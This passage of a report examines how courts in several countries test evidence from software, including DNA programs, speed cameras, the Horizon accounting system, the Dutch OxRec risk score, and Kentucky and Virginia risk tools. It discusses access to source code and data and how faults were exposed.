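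The programs have also disagreed widely in other cases. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) examines a federal case in which both programs produced results suggesting that the defendant had not contributed to a sample. The likelihood ratio in his favour was 24 from STRmix and between 1.2 million and 16.7 million from TrueAllele. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele solves uninterpretable DNA in mother and daughter double homicide* (2023) argues that both programs were right, because STRmix had used only about a tenth of the data. That may be so, but a jury that hears only one figure cannot know that another respected program would have given a very different one.

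Cybergenetics ran five unaffiliated programs on the sample from Anderson's gun, and all of them produced ratios similar to TrueAllele's. A judge could require a check with a second program whenever a sample is faint, since running one is easy and doesn't require source code.

### Asking for the source code

Validation studies check a program's answers without examining how it produces them. An expert with access to the source code can look for mistakes that appear only in unusual cases, which the studies may not include. Courts in neighbouring American states have disagreed about whether a defendant needs that access.

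Police in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd in 2017, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. TrueAllele linked one of the men, Corey Pickett, to a revolver and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for the software's code during the *Frye* hearing, before they cross-examined Perlin, but the trial judge refused.

The New Jersey Appellate Division, in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), reversed that refusal. It held that a defendant who shows a "particularized need" may see the code, the bug reports and the records of testing and design. The defence's experts must work under a protective order, which forbids them to pass the material on. In deciding whether a defendant has shown this need, a judge considers:

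- whether there is a rational basis for the order, including how far expert testimony supports the request;
- how specific the request is;
- how the court can protect the company's intellectual property;
- any other relevant facts of the case.

Pickett met this test largely through a detailed declaration by Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who had reviewed the code of two other DNA programs. The court reasoned that TrueAllele combines several sciences, including computer science, so a judge could not decide whether scientists accept the program without hearing from people who had checked that the software does what its designers intended. The Third Circuit rejected this argument in Anderson's case.

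New Jersey's highest court set a precedent in 2008 when it made the manufacturer of a breath-alcohol device open its code at drivers' request. An expert counted 19,500 errors, nine of which he thought could affect a reading, according to *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*. The court still admitted the readings because he could not say with reasonable certainty that the errors had caused a false result in the case. However, it ordered changes to the program.

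Within two weeks of the *Pickett* decision, prosecutors asked the court to reconsider it, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). STRmix's developers complained that briefs in the case had given the court incorrect information about their program (STRmix, 2021). The appeal judges had written that a review of STRmix's code uncovered errors that produced misleading results. According to *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, the coding errors that STRmix's creators had disclosed could understate a match but not overstate it.

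In New York, the same request failed partly because Wakefield's lawyers sent a demand to the prosecutors, who did not have the code, and never asked the judge to order its disclosure on the basis of a particular need. They also argued that the code was a witness whom Wakefield had a right to confront. The Court of Appeals answered that nobody can cross-examine source code, and that Perlin had testified in person. New York Appellate Digest (2022) points out that Rivera's opinion leaves room for a protective order in a future case.

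The prosecution did not give Anderson's lawyers TrueAllele's source code, but it gave them the algorithm, a log of changes and bug fixes, and the use of a computer running the program with about 27,000 DNA profiles to test. The Third Circuit held that this showed the defence could test the program, and it refused to authorise a "fishing expedition" through the code. One of Anderson's experts had already seen the code under a protective order in another case, though with less access than he wanted. He testified that programmers make about six errors per thousand lines on average. At that rate, the 170,000 lines TrueAllele had when Perlin testified in Wakefield's case would contain about 1,000 errors. But the expert did not identify any particular error that changed a result.

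These rulings are the best test of the prediction that a well-equipped opponent will find faults, and the results are mixed. Anderson's expert had seen some of the code and named no specific fault, but he may have known more than he could tell the court, because Anderson's lawyers never asked to lift the protective order from the earlier case. Gissantaner's team had access to the STRmix code but had not used it to undermine the program by the time of the appeal. By contrast, faults in FST, a New York City program, came to light after a federal judge opened its code.

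In September 2025 Civio won an order under freedom-of-information law for the source code of BOSCO, the Spanish electricity-discount program. It had asked for the code in 2018. The government refused, and the official transparency council then granted access to descriptions of the program but not to the code, according to Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025). Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* reports that, even without the code, Civio had shown by 2019 that the program turned away people who were entitled to the discount.

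Civio (2025) quotes the Spanish judges describing the ability to explain such programs as "an effective guarantee against arbitrariness or discriminatory bias". Civio did not have to be a party to a benefits dispute or show why it needed the code. Pickett had to be a party to a case and show why he needed the code, and his experts had to keep what they learned confidential, so another defendant facing the same program gains nothing from their work. The Spanish route is therefore better at exposing an error that affects thousands of people.

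It is also much slower. The case took about seven years, and a defendant in custody cannot wait that long. It is also unclear whether the judgment covers code owned by a private company like Cybergenetics, since BOSCO is the government's own tool. Vink (2026) reports in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio is preparing new requests based on the ruling, and that its first targets include social security and employment services, not courts or prisons.

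### Asking for the data behind a speed reading

German drivers challenging speed camera evidence have fought over something more limited than source code. In 1993 the Federal Court of Justice developed the doctrine of the standardised measurement procedure, which covers any method whose conditions and steps are fixed so that the same circumstances should produce the same result. For speed cameras, the national metrology institute approves the model, an official calibrates each device, and trained officers follow the manual.

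A judgment then needs to state only which method the police used and how much they deducted for possible error. The usual deduction is 3 km/h for speeds up to 100 km/h and 3 per cent above that, so a reading of 150 counts as 145. The court has to look further only if there are concrete signs of an error. This rule works much like the English presumption that computers are reliable, and it has the same flaw, because courts often refused to give the data to drivers who could not already show a fault.

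In November 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered the case of a driver whom a Bavarian court had fined €160 and banned from driving for a month for exceeding the speed limit by 30 km/h. He had asked for information that the authority held but had not put in the case file, including the raw measurement data, which an expert can use to recalculate the speed. The authority and the lower courts refused his request.

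Germany's Constitutional Court held that refusing the driver access to the data violated his right to a fair trial. A driver may in principle see such information if he asks in good time, specifies what he wants, and can connect it to the accusation and his defence. He does not have to point to an error first. This test resembles New Jersey's test for source code, although the two courts come from different legal traditions. But Pickett needed an expert's declaration to get the source code, whereas the German driver could get the data before deciding whether to hire an expert.

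The court left the doctrine in place, so a driver who finds nothing wrong in the data is still convicted in a short judgment. The doctrine also relies on the official approval being sound, and the approval of the Leivtec XV3, a speed-measuring device with a design fault, was not.

Some speed cameras delete the raw data after calculating the speed. The constitutional court of the German state of Saarland ruled in 2019 that courts there could not use readings from such a device, because the driver had no way to check them. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints from drivers in the same position, finding that they had not adequately shown why the right to a fair trial should oblige the authorities to store the data. A manufacturer can therefore avoid the 2020 ruling in most of Germany by designing a camera that does not store the raw data.

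### Searching with the prosecution's tool

Seized data raise a different difficulty because the software determines what people read. The Netherlands Forensic Institute, a government laboratory, built Hansken to process such data. Investigators load copies of phones, computers and servers into Hansken, which extracts messages, photographs, locations and deleted files. It puts them in one index that investigators can search by word, date, person or type of picture.

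The main risk for the defence is that messages helpful to the defendant are never found. Messages that Hansken finds are ordinary evidence, and a defendant can deny having written them, but neither side sees messages that the tool fails to extract or that nobody searches for. For example, a prosecutor may find the message "bring it tonight" but not the one that shows "it" was a drill.

Hansken became controversial after Dutch investigators obtained millions of messages from Ennetcom, a company that sold encrypted phones. In a 2018 case that relied on some of these messages, the defence argued that nobody had established the tool's reliability. The Amsterdam district court rejected the argument because the defence had not pointed to concrete errors in the messages. German courts treated speed cameras similarly.

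Dutch judges have been more receptive to requests to use Hansken. They have generally refused to hand over a whole dataset, which contains the private messages of people unconnected to the case, but have let lawyers propose search terms or search a selection with Hansken under supervision. In 2023 the Dutch Supreme Court gave guidance on data from EncroChat and Sky ECC, two similar phone services. A defence lawyer must give reasons for requesting access, and the trial judge weighs the request against the fairness of the trial as a whole.

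### From equality of arms to access

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the case for access to data starts from equality of arms between prosecution and defence, because the Convention does not mention software and the European Court of Human Rights leaves rules on admissibility to each country. If the prosecution chose its evidence by searching a large body of data, it had a chance to look for what it wanted. A defendant who sees only the selected items cannot show what they leave out, so he needs either the full data or a way to search it.

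The Strasbourg court accepted part of this argument in *Sigurður Einarsson v. Iceland* (2019). Icelandic prosecutors had seized a vast amount of data from Kaupthing, a bank that collapsed in 2008, and used search software to tag documents that might matter. After their convictions, four men connected with the bank complained that they had not been able to search the collection themselves.

The Strasbourg court distinguished between the whole collection and the tagged documents. Prosecutors had not read most of the collection either, so they had not knowingly withheld anything in it, although the court thought it would have been appropriate to let the defence search it too. Refusing further searches of the tagged documents would in principle raise a problem under the Convention. But the four men had never asked an Icelandic court to order one, and the Strasbourg court found no violation on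 this point.

In *Rook v. Germany* (2019), investigators had collected about 14 million electronic files in a commercial bribery case. The defendant's lawyers could examine the files at police premises and later received copies, but they complained that they had too little time to go through them. The court found no violation, because in a case of that size the defence does not need to read every item as long as its lawyers have a real chance to find what matters. The judgment makes good search software more important to a fair trial, since no defence team can get through 14 million files without it.

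*Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) is the strongest of these rulings for defendants. A Turkish court had convicted a teacher of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, mainly because intelligence data listed him as a user of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. He asked for the raw data and an independent examination, but the courts did not grant either request or explain why. The Grand Chamber held that he still had an interest in seeing the raw data even though he had access to official reports about it, and that he had had no real opportunity to challenge the evidence. It found violations of his right to a fair trial and other rights.

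After the judgment, a Turkish court retried him in 2024 and convicted him again. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found the same violations in the cases of more than 200 other people.

In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on EncroChat messages that German prosecutors had obtained from France. It held that a national court must disregard such evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact. The ruling enforces equality of arms by excluding evidence, which is unusual in civil-law systems, where judges normally weigh all of it.

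The argument has limits, as Rook's case showed. Equality of arms does not guarantee identical resources, and a defendant who never asks for a particular search is likely to lose. Gless adds that the Strasbourg court's case-by-case approach leaves states wide discretion. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI specifically regulates the use of AI output as evidence.

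England will soon test these ideas in how prosecutors disclose evidence. They must disclose material they do not intend to use if it might undermine their case or help the defence, and a fraud case can involve millions of documents. In 2025 the barrister Jonathan Fisher, who reviewed these rules for the government, recommended wider use of technology, including AI, to sort the material. By 2026 England was planning for the use of AI in disclosure.

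Human reviewers already miss documents, so AI review might well be an improvement. But suppose an AI system reviews a million documents and finds 90 per cent of the 500 that would help the defence. The other 50 stay hidden, and nobody has a reason to look for them. On the reasoning in the Icelandic case, the defence should at least be able to propose its own searches. A court could also order people to read a random sample of the documents the system rejected. If 999,000 were rejected and 50 of those mattered, a sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none of them, so a useful sample would have to be far larger.

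### What each request buys

Exclusion helps the defendant most, because the jury never hears the software's result, but it rarely succeeds against established DNA programs. Perlin testified in Anderson's case that American courts had ruled TrueAllele admissible in 37 cases. In a January 2025 brief, the State of New Jersey (2025) maintained that every American admissibility hearing had shown STRmix to be reliable. Both claims come from interested parties, and New Jersey's is compatible with Hillary's victory because his judge accepted STRmix in general. Neither claim shows how often prosecutors drop a weak result before a hearing.

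Most successful challenges have addressed something narrower than the program's overall reliability. Hillary won because one laboratory had skipped a step. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeal court, ruled for a defendant after the trial judge had admitted STRmix results without a *Daubert* hearing. These narrower arguments are also the easiest for a judge to understand.

Even an unsuccessful challenge can take substantial resources. Anderson's lawyers called two experts at a two-day hearing on the DNA evidence but lost. He then pleaded guilty while keeping the right to appeal on that evidence. He was sentenced to 78 months in prison and lost his appeal.

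Raw data cost far less to check than source code, and they bear directly on the defendant's own case. But a private expert's report on a speed camera can easily cost more than a €160 fine, so many drivers will pay for one only if they face a driving ban or have legal-expenses insurance. Using a search tool mainly takes lawyers' time, which poorer defendants lack, and a lawyer who does not know what the data contain has to guess at the search terms.

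Several of the people who got furthest in challenging software had help from an organisation with experience of such software. New York's Legal Aid Society, which has its own DNA unit, helped to defend Hillary. New Jersey's public defender represented Pickett and found an expert who already knew how to read this kind of code. Civio could continue the BOSCO case for seven years because it was not waiting for a verdict.

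## Software errors that reached the courts, and who found them

Most of the rulings on evidence software concerned access or scientific acceptance, and few courts had a proven fault before them. In each of the five histories below, someone proved a fault, so we can trace how it went unnoticed and what exposed it. Three are from common-law countries and two are from civil-law countries.

These five cases are a skewed sample because they include only errors that someone found. They can show how a fault got past particular safeguards, but not what share of faults any legal system catches.

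### Horizon and the missing money

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon recorded each sale and cash delivery and calculated how much money a branch should hold. Most branch managers were self-employed, and the Post Office held them liable for shortfalls. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors brought more than 900 cases of theft, fraud or false accounting that relied on Horizon figures. The Post Office, which claimed to have lost the money, brought about 700 of these cases itself and so decided what evidence to disclose in them.

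Horizon had many faults. In October 2015 a manager serving Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record a cash delivery of £8,000. The screen seemed to hang, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000. The branch therefore appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu searched its records and found 112 duplicated deliveries in the previous five years, most of which staff had corrected. Fujitsu's engineers could also alter a branch's records remotely, though the Post Office denied this for years.

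The criminal courts missed the faults in the Post Office's Horizon software. Because English law presumed that computers work properly, defendants had to produce evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that would have shown one. Many branch managers pleaded guilty to false accounting, often to avoid a theft charge, so nobody tested the figures in their cases.

Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, contested her case in 2010 with the help of a computer expert. Her lawyers asked for more of Fujitsu's data but did not get it, so her expert could only suggest ways Horizon might have failed, and a Fujitsu engineer rebutted them. By then Fujitsu had documented a bug that altered the balances of about 60 branches, but the Post Office did not tell the defence. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

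Civil courts also failed to find the software errors when the defendant had no money. The Post Office sued another manager, Lee Castleton, over a shortfall of about £26,000. He represented himself, lost in January 2007, and had to pay about £321,000 in costs.

The Post Office also had warnings from people it had hired. Forensic accountants it appointed in 2012 raised doubts about its cases, and it ended their work in 2015. In 2013 a barrister advised it that Fujitsu's main expert witness had known of bugs and left them out of his statements. The Post Office did not pass this advice on to the people convicted in its prosecutions.

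A litigation funder paid for 555 managers, led by the campaigner Alan Bates, to sue the Post Office together. Their expert obtained Fujitsu's Known Error Log, an internal list of faults that the Post Office had at first resisted handing over. The judge, Peter Fraser, examined 29 suspected bugs and concluded in December 2019 that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, about £46 million of which went on legal and funding costs.

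Official review came afterwards. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, a public body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice and can demand documents, received applications from convicted managers in 2015 and referred the first of them to the Court of Appeal in 2020. The court quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament cancelled most of the rest by statute in 2024.

### The undisclosed step in FST

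New York City's medical examiner built its own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in about 1,350 cases between 2011 and 2016. FST calculated a likelihood ratio at each of up to 15 locations on the genome and multiplied the results.

The code also contained a step that the laboratory's published description left out. If the DNA variants found at a location together made up at least 97 per cent of those in the population, FST dropped that location from the calculation without notifying the analyst.

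Almost anyone would fit the mixture at such a location, so dropping it usually changes little. But it can matter a lot to a man with a rare variant that is missing from the mixture. Suppose the other locations give a combined ratio of 5,000, and this one gives 0.02 because his variant did not show up. The full ratio is 5,000 × 0.02, or 100, but the jury hears 5,000 if the location is dropped. The laboratory maintained that the step had little effect on its results.

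A state panel of DNA specialists had approved FST in 2010, but the laboratory added the data-dropping step after its main validation tests. New York judges then admitted FST results for years without letting the defence see the code. A Brooklyn judge excluded the program in 2015, partly because outsiders could not inspect it, though he did not know about the dropped data. Other judges did not follow him.

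In 2016, in a federal gun case against Kevin Johnson, Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to give the defence FST's source code. An expert, the engineer Nathaniel Adams, read the code and found the step by comparing what the code did with what the laboratory had published. His declaration later helped Corey Pickett obtain TrueAllele's code in New Jersey.

At first only Johnson's defence could benefit from what Adams had found, because a protective order stopped him from telling anyone else. The news organisation ProPublica asked Caproni to lift the order. She did in 2017, and ProPublica published the code. By then the laboratory had switched to STRmix.

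### STRmix in Queensland

In March 2015 the authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that one of STRmix's coding errors had affected the DNA statistics in 60 criminal cases. The state's laboratory had used the program since late 2012, so the error may have lasted for about two years.

The error arose only with particular kinds of DNA mixture. A validation study can easily include none of these, and an affected likelihood ratio looks like any other. Defence lawyers and judges in Queensland had no reason to suspect the statistics in those 60 cases.

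As far as the public record shows, laboratory staff and the program's developers found the error without a court order. They had the code and ran the program on many samples every week, so they could notice odd results that a defendant with a single case would not recognise. If the program's errors could only understate a match, as the developers maintain, the defence had no reason to complain, and the laboratory was the only party likely to report them.

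But self-reporting depends on the organisation's willingness to look for its own errors. The same laboratory later stopped fully testing samples with small amounts of DNA and gave courts misleading statements about those samples. A journalist's podcast and an independent scientist drew attention to this, and it took a public commission of inquiry with power to compel evidence to establish the facts in 2022.

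### A speed camera with official approval

Germany's metrology institute approved the Leivtec XV3, a portable speed-measuring device, in 2009, and police used it for more than eleven years. The device sends out laser pulses and calculates a car's speed from how quickly the reflections get closer.

The suspected fault was that the reflection could come from different parts of the car during one measurement. Suppose the device follows a car for 10 metres, and meanwhile the strongest reflection jumps from the headlamps to a number plate half a metre further forward. The device counts 10.5 metres. A car travelling at 100 km/h would be measured at 105 km/h, and the usual deduction for error would not fully remove the difference.

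Under the German doctrine of standardised measurement procedures, courts relied on the approval of the device model, the calibration of each device and the officers' adherence to the manual. A court-appointed expert would normally check the calibration, the position of the device and the photograph. The reading could be wrong even when all three were in order.

Private experts exposed the fault by driving cars past the device in 2020, comparing its readings with reference measurements and publishing the discrepancies. They needed a device, a test track and time, but not the source code or a court's permission. In December the authorities tightened the conditions for a valid measurement. Further tests still produced wrong readings under the new conditions, and in March 2021 the manufacturer asked the police to stop using the device. The institute's own tests later confirmed errors larger than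 the permitted margin.

Such experts earn part of their living from drivers who contest fines, so they had a commercial reason to look for faults. Many also write reports for courts. In Germany, they thus played a role close to that of the motivated opponent in an adversarial system, but outside the trial.

Some appeal courts, including Oldenburg's, soon stopped treating measurement with the XV3 as a standardised procedure, which helped drivers whose cases were still open. Once a case is closed, German law does not allow a driver to reopen a fine of €250 or less on the basis of new facts, and a larger fine can be reopened on that basis only within three years.

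### OxRec and the swapped formulas

OxRec, the Dutch probation service's reoffending score, takes its name from the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, which researchers at Oxford University published in 2016. The Dutch version uses thirteen characteristics, including age, sex, income, drug misuse and a score for the person's neighbourhood. It estimates the chance that someone will commit any offence, or a violent one, within one or two years. For general reoffending, a chance below 30 per cent counts as low, 30 to 50 as average, and above 50 as high. For violence the boundaries are 10 and 30 per cent. Probation officers had to complete OxRec for everyone they advised on, and in 2023 and 2024 they used it more than 43,500 times a year.

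The account of what went wrong comes from Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch justice inspectorate's report on its first investigation of algorithms. The inspectors found three mistakes in the software, all dating from its introduction in 2018:

- The programmers had swapped the formulas for detainees and non-detainees, so the software set the risk too high for people who were not detained and too low for people who were.
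- The software counted anyone detained for less than six months as a non-detainee.
- For general reoffending, the software used a coefficient of 0.512 for drug problems, but the published model has 0.571.

Two of these mistakes cancelled each other out for short-term prisoners. The software wrongly sent them to the formula labelled "non-detainees", but the labels were swapped, so they got the correct formula for detainees. Correcting only the swap would have given them the wrong formula.

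OxRec is a Cox model, a type of regression that adds up a person's coefficients and multiplies a baseline rate of reoffending by e to the power of that sum. For people with a drug problem, the correct coefficient multiplies the rate by e^0.571, or 1.77, but the software's wrong coefficient multiplied it by e^0.512, or 1.67. The software therefore set their rate about 6 per cent too low, which lowered their predicted chance of reoffending by about two percentage points at most. A man who should have scored 51 per cent would score 49 and move from "high" to "average".

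Even correct software would have left a problem, because the model was built on a different population. Its coefficients come from the records of 37,100 people in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Dutch officers applied it to prisoners, convicted people outside prison, and suspects not yet convicted. The two countries also defined eleven of the thirteen characteristics differently. In Sweden a person counted as employed after at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch service also counted voluntary work and looking after children.

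Before introducing OxRec, the service asked the developers to test it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, so the tool ranked Dutch people less accurately. OxRec also greatly overestimated Dutch reoffending, so the developers lowered every prediction by the same factor, which corrects the average but cannot improve the ranking.

The Dutch version also omitted two characteristics used in the original, migration background and severe mental illness. The service left out migration background to avoid discrimination. Instead of recalculating the other coefficients, the developers gave every person 30.75 per cent of the migration coefficient, because that share of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background. There were no Dutch data on severe mental illness, so the software treated everyone as not having it, and people with psychosis got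 scores that were too low.

### What the 21 per cent measures

To estimate the combined effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of OxRec's inputs, more than 2.9 million. They scored each one with both the model as its developers intended it and the software as the probation service ran it, then compared the risk categories.

| Category from the service's software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
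|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the software set the percentage too low in three-quarters of the combinations, by 4.9 points on average. Where it was too high, the average error was 6.2 points, and some errors exceeded 15 points. Errors for violent reoffending were much smaller because its formulas for detainees and non-detainees differ less.

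About 21 per cent of the general scores fell in the wrong category. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, a report in the trade publication Security Management, misreported this as wrong estimates in about a quarter of the service's recommendations. The inspectorate's own summary could mislead readers in the same way, because it refers to 21 per cent of "cases". The figure comes from a simulation that counts each combination of characteristics once, regardless of how many real people have it. Half of the simulated people are women, for example, while most people who come before criminal courts are men.

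The real share could be much lower or higher. Suppose the software misclassifies 40 per cent of one type of defendant and 2 per cent of another. If the simulation contains equal numbers of both types, the overall figure is 21 per cent. If one real defendant in ten is of the first type, the true share is 5.8 per cent. If nine in ten are, it is 36.2 per cent.

The 21 per cent figure also combines different kinds of fault. The inspectors' reference model included migration background and severe mental illness, so part of the figure reflects the deliberate decision not to score people by origin. The inspectors did not publish a breakdown by cause.

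Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid did not examine how often the software had put real people in the wrong category, or what happened to them afterwards. The inspectors thought the service could have retrained OxRec on the data it had collected since 2018. Somebody should also be able to use that data to recalculate old scores, which could show how often the category was wrong.

### Why probation officers and courts did not notice

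OxRec was fairly transparent. Its formula and coefficients were public, and every probation report gave the percentage and the category. The published formula was correct, but the service's computers ran a faulty copy of it. Someone could have found the fault by working out a defendant's score by hand from their answers and comparing it with the one in the report. A programmer could have done this for one imaginary detainee before the launch. The inspectors concluded that the service had too few software tests to catch the mistakes.

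The law professor Gijs van Dijck studied the published model and warned in 2020 that its neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity. The probation service and the minister rejected the criticism, and the service took no steps to measure or prevent discrimination in the following five years. The service argued that the score changed predictions by only 0 to 2 per cent on average. The inspectors pointed out that a variable with so little effect is hard to justify if it also risks discrimination.

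The inspectors found 97 published judgments that mentioned an OxRec estimate, all of them for general reoffending. Judges cited the category, and occasionally the percentage, as support for the probation service's advice. A judge cannot tell from "average, 41 per cent" that the figure should have been 46. Defendants would also have had no reason to complain in most of the simulated combinations, because the score was too low.

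Probation officers were best placed to question a score, and they could depart from it if they gave reasons. Their final rating matched OxRec's in 78 per cent of cases. That figure does not show how often the tool changed their minds, because an officer and a tool that both use the criminal record will often agree anyway. A 2021 study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the person's offending history had the most influence on officers' final ratings, and that for violence OxRec mattered most.

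The software and training encouraged officers to agree with OxRec. The software showed the score and then immediately asked for the officer's own rating. A training podcast described officers' judgment without OxRec as no more reliable than a coin toss. It also suggested that an officer who thought the risk was average when the tool rated it low could check whether the score was only a point or two below the boundary, and adjust their judgment accordingly. Of the five officers the inspectors interviewed, some said they gave OxRec as much weight as their own estimate and had to think and explain less because of it. Others said they still had to justify their rating in full and could depart from the tool.

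Officers also lacked the information to spot a fault. The software did not show them the coefficients, so they could not tell which answers had raised a score, and they often never learned whether the person reoffended. Even an experienced officer could not see a five-point error in a single case. Officers disagreed with OxRec in 22 per cent of cases, but this did not lead anyone to the swapped formulas.

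The service's three tools for male sex offenders add up whole points and let officers see the points for each answer. The inspectors found no mistakes in the software's calculations for these tools. Officers agreed with them even more often, in 82.1 per cent of cases, although nobody had validated two of the three in the Netherlands. The tools also label risk differently from OxRec. One of them, the STATIC-99R, calls a 20 per cent chance of reoffending "high", whereas OxRec calls the same chance of general reoffending "low".

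### Discovery and suspension

The inspectorate found the swap because it could read the source code, the design documents and the record of past versions. It oversees the whole justice system and chose on its own to investigate the probation service, so no defendant had to suspect an error first. But it could not decide anyone's case, and it only recommended that the service repair or suspend OxRec.

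The inspectors warned the managers of the three probation organisations in July 2025. The service corrected the swap that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026. Claudia van Bruggen, the state secretary in charge of probation, told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) that stopping earlier would not have been responsible, because the service first needed new working arrangements to protect the quality of its advice. Officers now use structured professional judgment without OxRec, with safeguards such as a check by a second person.

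The government's formal response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), lists the swap as repaired but does not mention a repair to the six-month rule. The ministry still intends to bring OxRec back and promised a full check of the software first.

The ministry also argued that nobody can establish whether the errors changed any advice or sentence, because the advice always rested on human judgment that nobody can reconstruct. That is true of the advice, but the scores are arithmetic, so the service could at least recalculate them, identify the people whose category was wrong and tell their lawyers. A member of parliament asked whether anyone had demonstrably received a harsher punishment because of the algorithms. The answer was no (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie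 (JA21)*), but that means little if nobody has checked.

The state secretary's follow-up to parliament, due in autumn 2026, was to cover the inspectorate's recommendations and how any changes to the algorithms would affect public safety. The improvement programme's questions included whether the neighbourhood and income variables discriminate and whether the EU's AI Act applies. The probation service had argued that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning. The inspectorate considers it a high-risk AI system, so the Act's 2030 deadline for existing systems would apply. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) discusses this dispute, using OxRec to explore where traditional statistics ends and AI begins.

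### Testing the first two predictions

| Tool | How long the fault lasted | Safeguards that missed it | Who exposed it | What made that possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, England | Various bugs, from 1999 | Criminal trials, guilty pleas, the prosecutor's duty to disclose | 555 branch managers and their expert | Outside funding and Fujitsu's error records |
| FST, United States | About 2011 to 2016 | Expert approval, admissibility hearings | A defence expert | A judge's order to hand over the code |
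| STRmix, Australia | Up to about two years | Validation studies, trials | Apparently the laboratory and the developers | Their own code and daily use |
| Leivtec XV3, Germany | 2009 to 2021 | Official approval, calibration, courts | Private experts | Test drives with the device |
| OxRec, Netherlands | 2018 to 2025 | Probation officers, judges, software tests | The justice inspectorate | Official access to the code and documents |

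Adversarial trials were predicted to expose errors when the defence can inspect the tool and pay a competent expert, and seldom otherwise. Horizon and FST both support this prediction. In the Horizon cases, Misra had an expert but not the records and lost, while the 555 claimants had both and won. In New York, years of hearings without FST's code failed to reveal a step that Adams found once he had it. But both cases are famous because the search succeeded, so they support the prediction less than they seem to. Anderson's experts in Pennsylvania had a working copy of TrueAllele and part of its history, and they identified no error that changed a result. It is still unknown how often a well-equipped defence finds a real fault.

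The prediction about court-run trials was that judges would catch the faults that official experts look for and otherwise defer to the tool. Judges clearly deferred in both civil-law cases. German courts relied on the XV3's approval for more than a decade, and Dutch judges repeated OxRec's categories. A court-appointed expert who found the fault by examining the software unprompted would have refuted the prediction, but neither case had one. These cases don't test the other half of the prediction, that official experts catch missed calibrations and operators' mistakes, because such catches end in ordinary acquittals that nobody writes about.

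Official checks outside the trial had mixed results. The German institute approved a faulty device, and the English review commission waited for a civil judgment. In ten months, the Dutch inspectorate found errors that had gone unnoticed in seven years of court use, including some in defendants' favour that no defence lawyer would have pursued. But it started looking only in 2025, and common-law countries can create inspectorates too.

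## Field studies of scores in use

Dutch probation officers overrode OxRec's rating in 22 per cent of cases but did not discover that programmers had swapped its formulas. Researchers need records of the score, the official's decision and what the person did afterwards to learn whether overrides correct a tool's mistakes. American researchers have had these records from bail and sentencing courts for years. In Spain, outsiders have mostly had to rely on a few percentages from officials and auditors.

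### Kentucky and its bail default

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment before setting bail. If the tool rated a defendant low or moderate risk, the judge had to release him without money bail unless she gave a reason not to.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases from before and after the law. About 90 per cent of defendants qualified for release without money bail by default, but judges granted it to only 29 per cent of all defendants at the first bail decision, overriding the default for at least two-thirds of those who qualified. The share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and arrests before trial also increased.

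The same law also cut drug penalties, so this before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the tool's effect. The economist Alex Albright later measured the effect of one part of the reform, the lenient recommendation. The law attached it to low and moderate ratings but not to high ones, so she could compare similar cases with and without it. In borderline cases, the recommendation raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. If 30 of 100 borderline defendants would otherwise have got lenient bail, 39 to 42 got it with the recommendation.

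McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the predictions had not changed. Albright's explanation is that a judge faces less blame for a mistake when she can say she followed the tool's recommendation. So although Kentucky's judges overrode the tool most of the time, it still changed their decisions in close cases.

Some evidence suggests that following recommendations more often can reduce jail populations with little effect on reoffending. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* compares judges who usually followed a tool with judges who seldom did. Those who usually followed it released more than three times as many defendants, who reoffended at the same rate as those released by the other judges. Half of the variation between judges remained unexplained after the researchers accounted for age, area and previous job.

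### Virginia, where judges had other aims

In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. It adds up points for features such as age, employment and criminal record, and a low total produces a recommendation to keep the person out of prison. The legislature wanted fewer low-risk people in prison.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that Virginia's judges responded to the scores, but that the tool produced no detectable gain in public safety and did not reduce imprisonment. In a 2019 version, they had reported that defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Their simulations suggest that if judges had followed every recommendation, they would have imprisoned fewer people,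 with slightly more reoffending.

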